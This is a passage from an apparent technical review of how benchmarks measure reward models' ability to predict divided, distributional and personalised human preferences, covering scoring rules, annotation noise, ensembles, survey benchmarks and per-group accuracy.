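Zhang and colleagues then used their classification model to search for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with an automated judge. They read the 50 prompts that the model ranked as most divisive. In 21, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. Eight were ambiguous. In six of those, a chatbot asked for clarification, and the judge preferred a different response in five. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability. This would make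 the results fairer to cautious chatbots, but the benchmark would then provide little information about refusals.

More recent evidence suggests that language models can be less certain where people disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models questions about court opinions that three people had also answered, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an option. The less the people agreed, the less certain the models were. But the task is very different from comparing chatbot responses, and having such an option isn't always enough, since Zhang and colleagues' judge could also have called a tie. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) took another approach, fine-tuning judges to predict the distribution of human judgements instead of a single verdict.

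### Reward models on Infinity-Chat

Infinity-Chat has 25 judgements of each item, so it shows much more clearly which responses people disagree about. Besides the pairwise votes, Jiang and colleagues collected 18,750 ratings of individual responses, covering 15 responses to each of 50 prompts. They compared people's average ratings and preferences with the scores of six leading reward models, four automated judges and 56 language models. For the language models, the score reflected how well the model predicted the response.

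In all three groups, scores correlated less with human averages when the responses were of similar quality or when annotators disagreed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models do worse on such pairs because their training data consists mostly of pairs with clearer differences and more agreement.

Some of this drop could occur even if a reward model judged every pair equally well. Choosing the most contested pairs removes those with lopsided votes, which narrows the range of human averages and so lowers the correlation. The smallest subset contained the most contested 60% of pairs. If people's average preferences follow a bell curve and these pairs are the middle 60%, the standard deviation falls by more than half. That alone would reduce a correlation of, say, 0.25 to about 0.12.

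*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people and models rate the severity of cyberbullying, also found that models made more errors where people disagreed. Part of the link was mechanical, because a majority label can easily change when the votes are close. The averages in Infinity-Chat have a similar weakness, because replacing a few annotators could change which response has the higher average on a nearly even pair.

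The correlations also don't show whether the models' score gaps are too wide. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would turn a predicted split of 60/40 into about 98/2 without changing its correlation with people's averages. Jiang and colleagues worry that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally, which pushes a policy towards one of them for no good reason. Testing that requires comparing the split implied by each score gap with the 25 annotators' votes.

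## How can a benchmark score predictions of a whole population's preferences?

A distributional benchmark compares the preference split a model predicts for a pair of responses with the split researchers measure among people. It can also test a standard reward model, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the model's two scores into a predicted split. The benchmark needs a rule for scoring the predicted split against the measured one.

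Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. The table shows scores for three possible predictions. Accuracy is the chance that a prediction matches a randomly chosen person's preference, with a coin toss picking the response when the prediction is 50/50.

| Predicted split | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 60% | infinite | 0.40 | 0.40 |
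| 60/40 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Accuracy gives predictions of 100/0 and 60/40 the same score, because both favor A. It also scores 100/0 above 50/50, although 50/50 is much closer to the true split.

Log loss, the penalty that developers use to train reward models, is −log of the probability that the model gave to each vote. The 60/40 prediction has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673. The 100/0 prediction gives zero probability to the choice that 40% of people make, so its loss is infinite. A 99/1 prediction would have a loss of 1.85.

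If the true share is p and the model predicts q, the expected Brier score (the average squared error) is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't affect the first part, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Too much or too little confidence makes the score worse. This score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicting the true probability gives the best expected result. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule.

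Even a perfect prediction has a log loss of 0.673 on a pair where people split 60/40, compared with 0.199 on a 95/5 pair, so a model can look better on one benchmark just because people agree more on that benchmark's pairs. Subtracting the lowest possible loss for each pair removes this effect and leaves the KL divergence. On the 60/40 pair, the KL divergence is 0 for a prediction of 60/40 and 0.020 for a prediction of 50/50.

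Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares. With two responses, it is the gap between the predicted and true shares for response A.

### Questions with more than two answers

When a survey question offers several answers, a model can predict the overall shares almost correctly and still give one answer no share at all. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model predicts that nobody will choose an answer that one person in ten chose. A prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% has the same total variation distance and gives every answer a share.

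Jensen–Shannon distance, the usual measure in survey benchmarks, does separate these predictions. It takes the KL divergence of the predicted and true distributions from their average, averages the two results and takes the square root. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. The prediction that omits an answer is 0.24 from the truth, and the other is 0.10. Natural logarithms make every distance about 17% smaller, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which base they use.

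On a rating scale, some wrong answers are also closer than others. Suppose half of people rate a response 2 out of 5 and half rate it 4. A prediction that everyone will choose 3 and a prediction that everyone will choose 5 both get the worst possible total variation distance, because neither overlaps with the real ratings. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move to match the real ratings, multiplied by how far it moves. For "everyone chooses 3", all of it moves one point, for a distance of 1. For "everyone chooses 5", half moves one point and half moves three, for a distance of 2.

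Wasserstein distance has a flaw too, because it can give the same score to a prediction that exaggerates disagreement and one that misses it. Predicting that half of people will choose 1 and half will choose 5 has a distance of 1, the same as predicting that everyone will choose 3.

### Noise in the measured split

The discussion so far has assumed that the true split is known, but benchmark builders have to estimate it from votes. With n votes, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a pair on which the population splits 60/40, the table shows the standard error and the average total variation distance between the measured split and each of two predictions, all in percentage points.

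| Votes per pair | Standard error | Distance if the model predicts 60/40 | Distance if the model predicts 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.5 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| 25 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 10.1 |

Total variation distance rewards predicting the true split only when the measured split is close to it. With four votes per pair, even a model that predicts the true split exactly is an average of 21 points away from the measured split, slightly worse than a model that predicts 50/50. With one vote per pair, the best prediction under this measure would be 100/0.

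*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of a competition in which teams predict how annotators will disagree about a text. The organisers dropped log loss after earlier work found that it behaved counterintuitively. They scored predictions about whether social media replies were ironic by Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance when there are two labels. The winning system scored 0.422, and a baseline that predicted the same split for every reply scored 0.518. Each reply had only about five annotators, so even a perfect prediction of the population's split would score about 0.35 if people split 70/30 on every reply. Much of the winner's error could therefore be noise in the labels.

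Squared error handles small panels better. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small panel adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error. For a 60/40 pair, that amount is 0.06 with four votes and 0.0024 with 100. Predicting 50/50 adds another 0.01, so the perfect model scores better on average at any panel size.

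A benchmark can also estimate the noise from the votes and subtract it. If s is the share of n votes that went to A, the estimate is s(1 − s)/(n − 1). For a 3 to 1 vote, that is 0.1875/3, or 0.0625. The estimate is poor for any one pair but becomes reliable when averaged over thousands.

For ranking models by squared error alone, one vote on each of many pairs is better than many votes on a few, because the choice of pairs also adds noise. The 16,038 single votes in PPE can therefore be used to test predicted splits, though not to identify which pairs are contested. Estimating the noise and checking how models do on contested pairs require repeated votes.

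### Polling a set of reward models

Developers can predict how a population's preferences split by converting a score gap into a probability or by combining the outputs of several reward models. Fang and colleagues list such ensembles as one of three families of distributional reward model. The others predict either a mean and variance or a probability for each rating.

Halpern and colleagues give each reward model in the set a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The predicted split is the total weight of the models that score A above B:

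p̂ = Σ αⱼ × [1 if rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B), otherwise 0]

The set is pairwise calibrated if p̂ equals the human share p on every pair. Its calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p)². If four models have equal weight and three prefer the short necklace answer, the predicted split is 75/25, whatever the size of their score gaps.

An ensemble can represent patterns of preference that a single score can't. In the earlier example of a divisive joke (A), a plain answer (B) and a clumsier version of that answer (C), people split evenly between A and B and between A and C, but nearly everyone preferred B to C. If half the models in an ensemble rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them B, C, A, the ensemble reproduces both even splits, and every model prefers B to C.

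#### How many models does it take?

Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of reward models whose size is proportional to 1/ε can keep the calibration error below ε. The reason is the same as for votes. If we draw k people at random and give each one a reward model that copies their preferences exactly, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 such models, it is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, however large the population is.

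The proof shows that a small set exists, but not how to find it, because nobody knows people's exact reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even with one prompt, a finite list of responses and exact knowledge of every split. Halpern and colleagues therefore use an approximate method. They train one reward model on the vote shares, train each later model on the remaining error, and readjust all the weights after each addition.

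They also worry that a calibrated set might include models with extreme views, since each could later train its own chatbot. They prove that outliers can be removed without losing much calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. On MultiPref, even a model that always sides with the majority goes against about 37% of votes. By their definition, an outlier must disagree with people more than twice as often as the best possible model, so here it must go against at least 74% of votes.

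#### Do the ensembles beat a single model?

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of up to eight models on four datasets. They compared each set's error with the lowest error a single model could reach if it had to predict 100/0 or 0/100 on every pair. Two to four models were often enough to beat this limit, and the gains tapered off at around six.

That limit is easy to beat on contested data. If a share m of annotators choose the majority response, predicting 100/0 in favor of that response gives a squared error of (1 − m)², while predicting 50/50 gives (m − 0.5)². The first error minus the second is 0.75 − m, so always predicting 50/50 beats the best single model on any dataset where the average majority share is below 75%.

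| Dataset | Average majority share | Squared error of the single-model limit, compared with always predicting 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 higher |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 higher |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | 0.01 lower |
| Reddit summaries | 84% | 0.09 lower |

On MultiPref, an ensemble could beat the limit by a wide margin without learning anything about which pairs people disagree on. The result on Reddit summaries is more impressive because making the same guess for every pair would fail there. PersonalLLM is less informative about people because its "annotators" are scores from other models. A harder baseline would be a single well-trained Bradley–Terry model that learns from vote shares and converts its score gaps into probabilities.

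There is better evidence that the models in each set learned different preferences. Halpern and colleagues had the models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and measured how similar the rankings were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Similarity between models trained on MultiPref ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, so some pairs tended to rank responses in opposite orders. The Reddit models were more alike, with similarities from 0.22 to 0.50.

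### Three kinds of pluralism

Predicting a population's split is only one way for an AI system to take account of disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
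- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully reflecting a particular perspective, such as a culture or a school of philosophy, when the user or developer asks for it.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

If asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would explain the case for each. A steerable one would answer from a given point of view, such as that of someone who dislikes yellow metals. If 60% of people would say silver, a distributionally pluralistic chatbot would say silver in 60% of conversations.

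These definitions describe systems that write answers, while a reward model only scores them. Distributional pluralism has the closest equivalent for reward models, which is predicting what share of people prefer each response. A benchmark can test this using only pairs of responses and people's votes on them. Testing steerability requires giving the reward model information about a person or group and comparing its scores with their choices. A benchmark could approximate a test of Overton pluralism by checking whether a reward model scores a response that covers several views higher than a one-sided response. But people may also disagree about which of those responses is better. For example, the user who wanted a quick opinion on necklaces might prefer the one-sided one.

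### Predicting survey answers

Most distributional benchmarks use opinion surveys, which have large samples and known populations. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) established this approach by turning each survey question into a target distribution of answers. Some respondents can count more than others in this distribution. For example, if a survey reached too few young people, each young respondent gets more weight.

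GlobalOpinionQA extends this to many countries. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 2,088 questions about politics, society and values, which make 28,763 question-country pairs. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a health benchmark that covers all three kinds of pluralism. Its distributional part has 1,857 multiple-choice questions, including one about what to do if your overweight 12-year-old refuses to lose weight. *SimBench* (2025) is broader, with 7,167 test cases for whole populations and 6,343 for demographic groups.

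In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues found that language models usually matched survey answers less well after the training that turns them into helpful assistants. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the Jensen–Shannon distance between its answers and those of US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Shetty and colleagues later found a similar pattern on health questions, where models without that training often came closest to people's answers. We would expect this if training on a single reward pushes a model to repeat the most popular answer.

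More recent methods do better by simulating a varied population. Wu, Chen and colleagues use public statistics to build demographic groups based on age, gender and any other traits, such as religion or education, that a language model selects as relevant to the question. Their method uses language models to write several perspectives for each group and predict an answer distribution from each perspective, then averages the distributions. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance on GlobalOpinionQA, where lower is better. Modular Pluralism is an older method that combines models trained on text from different communities.

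| Language model | Asked directly | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

For comparison, Sorensen and colleagues report a distance of 0.26 between Japanese and US respondents. The best predictions of a country's opinions are therefore off by about as much as the US and Japanese publics differ, although the two papers may have used different questions or logarithm bases.

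Some of the improvement may come from spreading probability more evenly across the answers rather than from better information about each country. Wu, Chen and colleagues read the models' probabilities at a "temperature" of 0.1, which exaggerates differences between them. If this setting applied to the predicted shares, a 60/40 prediction would become about 98/2, and averaging many perspectives would soften such extremes. The method also worked slightly better when it weighted groups equally than when it weighted them by estimated size, which is odd if its success depends on an accurate picture of the population. A baseline that gave every answer the same probability would help settle this.

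Training directly on survey results can work better still, but not reliably. On questions left out of training, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 0.217, the best result in the comparison, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.539 after the same procedure.

#### Giving surveys to reward models

All of these results are for language models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applies the test to reward models. It uses a reward model to score each possible answer to a survey question, converts the scores into a distribution, and compares that distribution with people's answers.

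The result depends on how the scores are converted into a distribution, because rescaling them can make the distribution more or less extreme, as it does for preference pairs. A survey measures how many people hold an opinion, while a reward model estimates how much people would like a chatbot to express it. Someone who supports a policy might still prefer a chatbot that stays neutral.

### Predicting preferences between responses

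Tests that use chatbot responses are closer to what reward models do, but they have far fewer votes per item. The main results on HelpSteer2-Disagreements, the set of repeated ratings behind HelpSteer2, come from Wang, He and colleagues, who compared their diffusion reward model with simple baselines. The table gives some of the distances.

| Quality rated | Measure | Diffusion model | Same mix for every response |
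|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness | Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 |
| Correctness | Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness | Jensen–Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 |

The Jensen–Shannon figures are divergences, without the square root, so they aren't comparable with the survey results. On correctness, which prediction scores better depends on the measure. One possible reason is that the model usually predicts ratings in the right part of the scale but gets the exact share of each rating wrong, an error that Wasserstein distance penalizes less heavily than Jensen–Shannon divergence.

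Noise probably accounts for a good part of these distances. Suppose half the population would rate a response 2, the other half would rate it 4, and three people rate it. Three raters can't divide evenly, so even a model that predicted the population perfectly would have an average Wasserstein distance of 0.5. A benchmark could estimate how close a score of 0.804 is to the noise by comparing separate groups of raters.

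Halpern and colleagues report ensemble results on MultiPref, but a constant prediction of 50/50 would also beat their limit. Infinity-Chat is the best suited of the three to measuring splits because it has 25 votes per pair. However, Jiang and colleagues report only correlations between reward models' scores and people's averages. Converting those models' score gaps into probabilities and computing Brier scores would test the predicted splits using existing data.

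### Does success on surveys carry over?

None of these papers tests the same models on both surveys and response preferences, so the evidence is indirect, and it mostly suggests caution about generalizing from one to the other, because the causes of disagreement are different. Survey answers are a few words long and differ in content, while Zhang and colleagues found that length and formatting were among the most common reasons for disagreement about chatbot responses. Knowing how Japanese and American views on immigration differ does little to help predict who will prefer a longer chatbot response.

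Leonardelli and colleagues' competition provides some evidence about transfer between tasks. Its four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The winning team first trained its model on more than 40 other datasets in which people disagree. This improved its results on the irony dataset but made no difference on the other three.

Some systems did well across all four datasets, but they used information about the annotators that a reward model wouldn't normally have. The three best teams predicted how each annotator would label an item and then combined those predictions into a distribution. They could do this because every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data. In two of the datasets, the same four people labelled every item, so the target was the opinions of four known individuals rather than of a population. The top teams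 also used the explanations that those annotators wrote for their labels.

A direct test would be to run a few dozen reward models on both a survey benchmark and a response benchmark, and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. Until someone does this, a good score on GlobalOpinionQA is evidence that a model can predict opinions, and developers who want to know how well it predicts preferences between responses should measure that directly.

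### What does the measured split represent?

More votes reduce sampling error, but they don't correct for sampling the wrong people. MultiPref's votes come from 227 people on a recruitment platform and HelpSteer2's from annotators in the United States. A thousand votes from either pool would give a precise estimate of what that pool prefers, but the estimate could still be far from what a chatbot's users in Indonesia or Nigeria prefer. Surveys are stronger here because researchers usually design them to represent a defined population.

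The split can also include answers that don't reflect a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that standard preference training assumes each person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers recovers the truth when people disagree. A distributional benchmark drops the last assumption but still relies on the other two. Suppose 80% of annotators have settled views that divide 70/30, and the rest choose at random. The measured split will average 66/34 however many people vote. A model that predicts 66/34 gets the best score, even though the random answers have shifted that split away from the settled views.

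Even the true split in a population's preferences can be ambiguous. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what combined preferences measure when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, everyone might be happy with either, or the 40% might find the more popular one useless. The difference matters to a developer, and asking people which responses they would accept, as well as which they prefer, would reveal it.

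### Should a model match the split?

A distributional benchmark rewards a model for matching how annotators' votes split, even when some of those votes are mistakes. If some annotators prefer a program that crashes to one that works, the benchmark would penalise a reward model for being certain that the working program is better. The benchmark's builders therefore have to leave out such pairs or score them by which response is actually correct.

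Accurately predicting how users split on a matter of taste is useful, but a chatbot doesn't necessarily need to reproduce that split. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A chatbot that always gives short answers pleases 60% of users. One that randomly gives short answers 60% of the time and long answers otherwise pleases 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Random variation has other benefits, particularly in creative work, where Halpern and colleagues suggest using it to keep a model from repeating the same few ideas.

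On sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues note that a distributionally pluralistic model would express harmful views as often as the population does, unless developers set limits on which answers are reasonable. They also note that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious target population.

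Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. The same predictions can lead to different choices if the goals differ. If nine people would rate response A 9 out of 10 and one would rate it 1, while all ten would rate response B 7, A has the higher average (8.2 against 7) but B is better for the least satisfied person. Sorensen and colleagues propose benchmarks that make the choice of goal explicit by modelling each member of a "jury" and stating the rule that combines their ratings.

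## How can a benchmark test whether a model serves particular people and groups?

A model can perfectly predict how a population's preferences split without predicting which people prefer which response. Suppose two people judge the same pairs, always choose opposite responses and never change their minds. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the responses has to rank each pair the same way for both people, so it matches only one of them each time and its accuracy can't exceed 50%. A personalised reward model, which also receives information about the person, could reach 100%.

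How consistently each person chooses limits a personalised model's accuracy. If someone picks their usual response to a pair 90% of the time, a model that knows their tastes can be right 90% of the time on average. The formula that turns agreement between people into a range for the accuracy ceiling also works here if the agreement rate is replaced with the rate at which people repeat their own choices. The 68% repeat rate in the small study of chatbot responses would put the personalised ceiling between 68% and 80%, although this range is rough because participants could also call the responses about the same.

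Partial information about a person raises the accuracy a model can reach only when it changes which response is the best guess. Suppose younger people choose the short necklace answer 90% of the time, older people choose it 60% of the time, and the two groups are equally large. A model without access to ages does best by always picking the short answer, which scores 75%. Giving it ages doesn't help, because the short answer is still the best guess for both groups. If older people chose the short answer only 40% of the time, ages would raise the highest possible accuracy from 65% to 75%, because the model could pick the other answer for older people.

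### Pairs built from one person's needs

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 preference pairs for *Personalized RewardBench*, each tied to one person's question about entertainment, lifestyle or society. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset for personalised question answering. The asker's earlier questions serve as a user profile, and the key points in the asker's own account of the question form a personal rubric (*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, 2026). A typical rubric has about five points.

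In an invented example, someone asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift and explains that it is for a sister who has sensitive skin and plays a lot of sport. The rubric could then include skin reactions and durability. Ma and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, each question with its profile and rubric, and had it write one response that covers the rubric's points and another that avoids them. In this example, the second response might discuss fashion and resale value. The benchmark labels the response that follows the rubric as chosen and the other as rejected.

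Five annotators divided up the responses and scored each one from 1 to 5. Ma and colleagues then had the model rewrite any response that drew criticism, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The table gives the range of average scores across the three subjects.

| Quality | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the personal rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |
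| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |

The rejected responses scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than the chosen ones on every measure of general quality, so a reward model could often pick the right response without knowing anything about the person asking. This gap is evidence against Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the two responses differ only in how well they suit that person.

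The standard version of the test withholds the user profile, because most reward models have not learned to use one. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72.4% on entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. These scores can't measure how well a model adapts to a person, since it had no information about the person. Ma and colleagues attribute them to overlap between personal needs and generally good advice. In one workplace question, for example, the rubric includes communicating with a supervisor, which is sensible advice for almost anyone.

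When Gemini also received the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences. Some of the gap could instead come from models wrongly predicting what most people who ask that question would want. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because each question has only one asker. If it used the same two responses for two askers with opposite rubrics, any model without the profile would score exactly 50%, and a higher score would have to come from using the profile.

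Adding the profile to the input as a raw list of earlier questions made ready-made reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the profile into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. Among reward models that Ma and colleagues trained, profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for those built on an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of 15 for those built on a 3-billion-parameter one.

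#### Does the score predict better responses?

Ma and colleagues also used six reward models to steer a small language model in two experiments. In the first, which used best-of-N sampling, each reward model chose among 16 responses. In the second, the researchers trained the language model on the reward scores with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. Another language model then judged how well the responses met each asker's rubric.

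The ranking of the six reward models on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. For an older personalised benchmark, the correlations were at most 0.09 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their correlation strong, but with only six models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The benchmark correctly identified the best model, InternLM2-7B, but ranked the 1.8-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 last, although it came second in both experiments.

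#### Do these pairs resemble real disagreements?

The near-perfect scores with the rubric show that the labels follow clearly from it. But a chatbot would rarely write a response that avoids everything the user cares about, so the choice between real responses is usually closer. The askers also never saw the two responses, and some might have preferred the rejected one because it was shorter or easier to read.

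The rubrics in Personalized RewardBench mostly record context that the question left out, so the benchmark tests whether a model can infer what someone needs to know. It is a weak test of whether a model can learn that someone dislikes long answers. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, however, length contributed to more disagreements than underspecified prompts did.

### Pairs that users chose between themselves

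*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses people's actual choices instead. Its benchmark, which has the confusingly similar name PersonalRewardBench, covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings. Ryan and colleagues kept people with at least five preference pairs, then used language models to select questions that suited personalisation and pairs on which five automated judges disagreed. The median number of pairs per person is 7 in the Chatbot Arena data and 22 in PRISM.

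Their method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model guess why a person made each choice and tests whether the explanations help predict that person's other choices. It then uses the explanations that help to write a short description of the person, called a persona, and adds the most informative past choices as examples. The table shows accuracy for one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, used either as an automated judge or as the basis for a trained reward model.

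| Model and information about the person | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, none | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge, demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| Judge, past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Trained reward model, none | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Trained reward model, persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The judge did better when given a user's past choices, but not when given demographic details. The reward model trained on other users' choices did much better than the judge, even without any information about the individual, and adding a persona improved it by less than a point, well within the margin of error. On these data, learning users' general preferences has helped far more than learning an individual's.

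This doesn't show that people's tastes are nearly the same, because the methods may learn too little from a few choices, and the pairs that divide automated judges aren't necessarily the ones that divide people. Only one participant took part in each PRISM conversation, so nobody can calculate how often two participants would agree on the same pair, and the accuracy ceiling for a general model is unknown. A score of 64% might be close to that ceiling or far below it. Measuring how much personalisation could add would require several people to judge the same pairs, and some of them to judge the pairs twice.

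### Simulated people

Researchers can avoid these gaps in the data by simulating people, who can judge any number of pairs any number of times. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Freedman simulates annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by giving each one weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and purity. Three quarters of the 16th-century annotators are "traditionalists", who put high weights on authority and purity. Because the weights are known, researchers can check whether a personalised reward model recovers them. The test shows only whether a method works when the researcher's assumptions about people hold.

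Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested how well results from simulated users carry over to real ones. They had a language model extract facts about users from real chatbot conversations and from three synthetic datasets. The share of facts that annotators doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations than for the synthetic datasets. When annotators were unsure about a fact, the most common reason was that the model had overgeneralised, for example by concluding that someone "is learning French" from a single translation request.

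Five language models then wrote responses using facts that annotators had marked as relevant. The annotators judged 54.6% of these personalised responses to be no better than a generic one. Automated judges scored the personalised responses higher than people did. Several of these judges favoured responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, which made little difference to the human annotators. Scores from reward models trained on the human ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings.

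These annotators were judging on behalf of someone else, and they agreed only modestly with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.31). The users themselves might have liked the personalised responses more, or found them more intrusive. Still, a benchmark that uses simulated users and language-model judges could overstate progress at both steps.

### Whose preferences do reward models match?

Benchmarks can also test how well a model serves groups, which have more data than individuals. *Reward Model Perspectives* compares seven reward models' scores for survey answers with the answers of 60 groups in the United States. The match depended mostly on the reward model. In a similar test on PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the ranking of groups by how well they matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. On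 the US surveys, the models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education.

One possible explanation is that some groups' answers are more evenly spread. A reward model whose scores barely differ produces a nearly flat distribution of answers, which fits these groups best whatever their opinions are. Including a flat distribution in the comparison would test this. Most of the results are from 2024, so they may not describe current models.

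Another approach is to compare the average scores that reward models give to different groups' text. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences in every model it tested, though they were smaller in two models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) studied a larger pool of models and reached the conclusion in its title. But raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so a gap between two groups' averages doesn't show that the model chooses the wrong response for one group more often.

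A benchmark can test this directly by measuring accuracy within each group. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) uses the probability that a reward model ranks a group's preferred response higher, and calls the model fair when that probability is about equal across groups. But if one group typically splits 90/10 and another splits 60/40, even a model that knows each person's group can reach at most 90% accuracy for the first and 60% for the second. A model at those ceilings could equalize its accuracy only by serving the first group worse. Reporting each group's ceiling beside its accuracy would show which gaps a better model could close.

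#### Comparing countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset much better suited to these tests. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure agreement on the same responses, though ten votes give only a rough estimate of how preferences split. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which gives a personalised model more past choices to learn from.

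The dataset's responses are unusual too. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within each country. They also found that 21 language models gave similar answers in English, which fitted only 41% of people's preferences. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, for example, some people prefer a reply that draws on religious faith and others prefer a secular one. When every response is secular, annotators' choices can't reveal this difference.

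For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a language model write several responses at once that represent diverse values. This makes differences between people easier to learn, but it probably also makes people disagree more than they would about two ordinary chatbot responses. The dataset's agreement rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often people agree in everyday use.

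### Average and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all choices that a model predicts correctly, so larger groups count for more. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it serves least well. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's choices come from group 1 and 20% from group 2:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 50% | 74% | 50% |
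| Model Y | 72% | 68% | 71.2% | 68% |

Model X has the higher average, although it does no better than chance for group 2. Model Y scores 8 points lower than X on group 1 and 18 points higher on group 2. If the benchmark had sampled both groups equally, Y would have the higher average, by 70% to 65%. A developer who reports only an average is therefore assuming that the benchmark's mix of people is similar to the chatbot's users.

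Averages can hide even larger errors when a model predicts what share of people prefer each option. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall 50/50 split exactly right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

Worst-group accuracy needs plenty of data for every group. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies the same idea to individuals and reports accuracy for the worst-served 10%, 20% and 50% of PRISM users. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 65% for everyone, and each person has ten test pairs. The 10% of people with the lowest scores would still average about 37% by chance. Using half of each person's pairs to identify the worst-served people and the other half to measure their accuracy would remove this bias.

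### Objections to personalised benchmarks

#### Too little data per person

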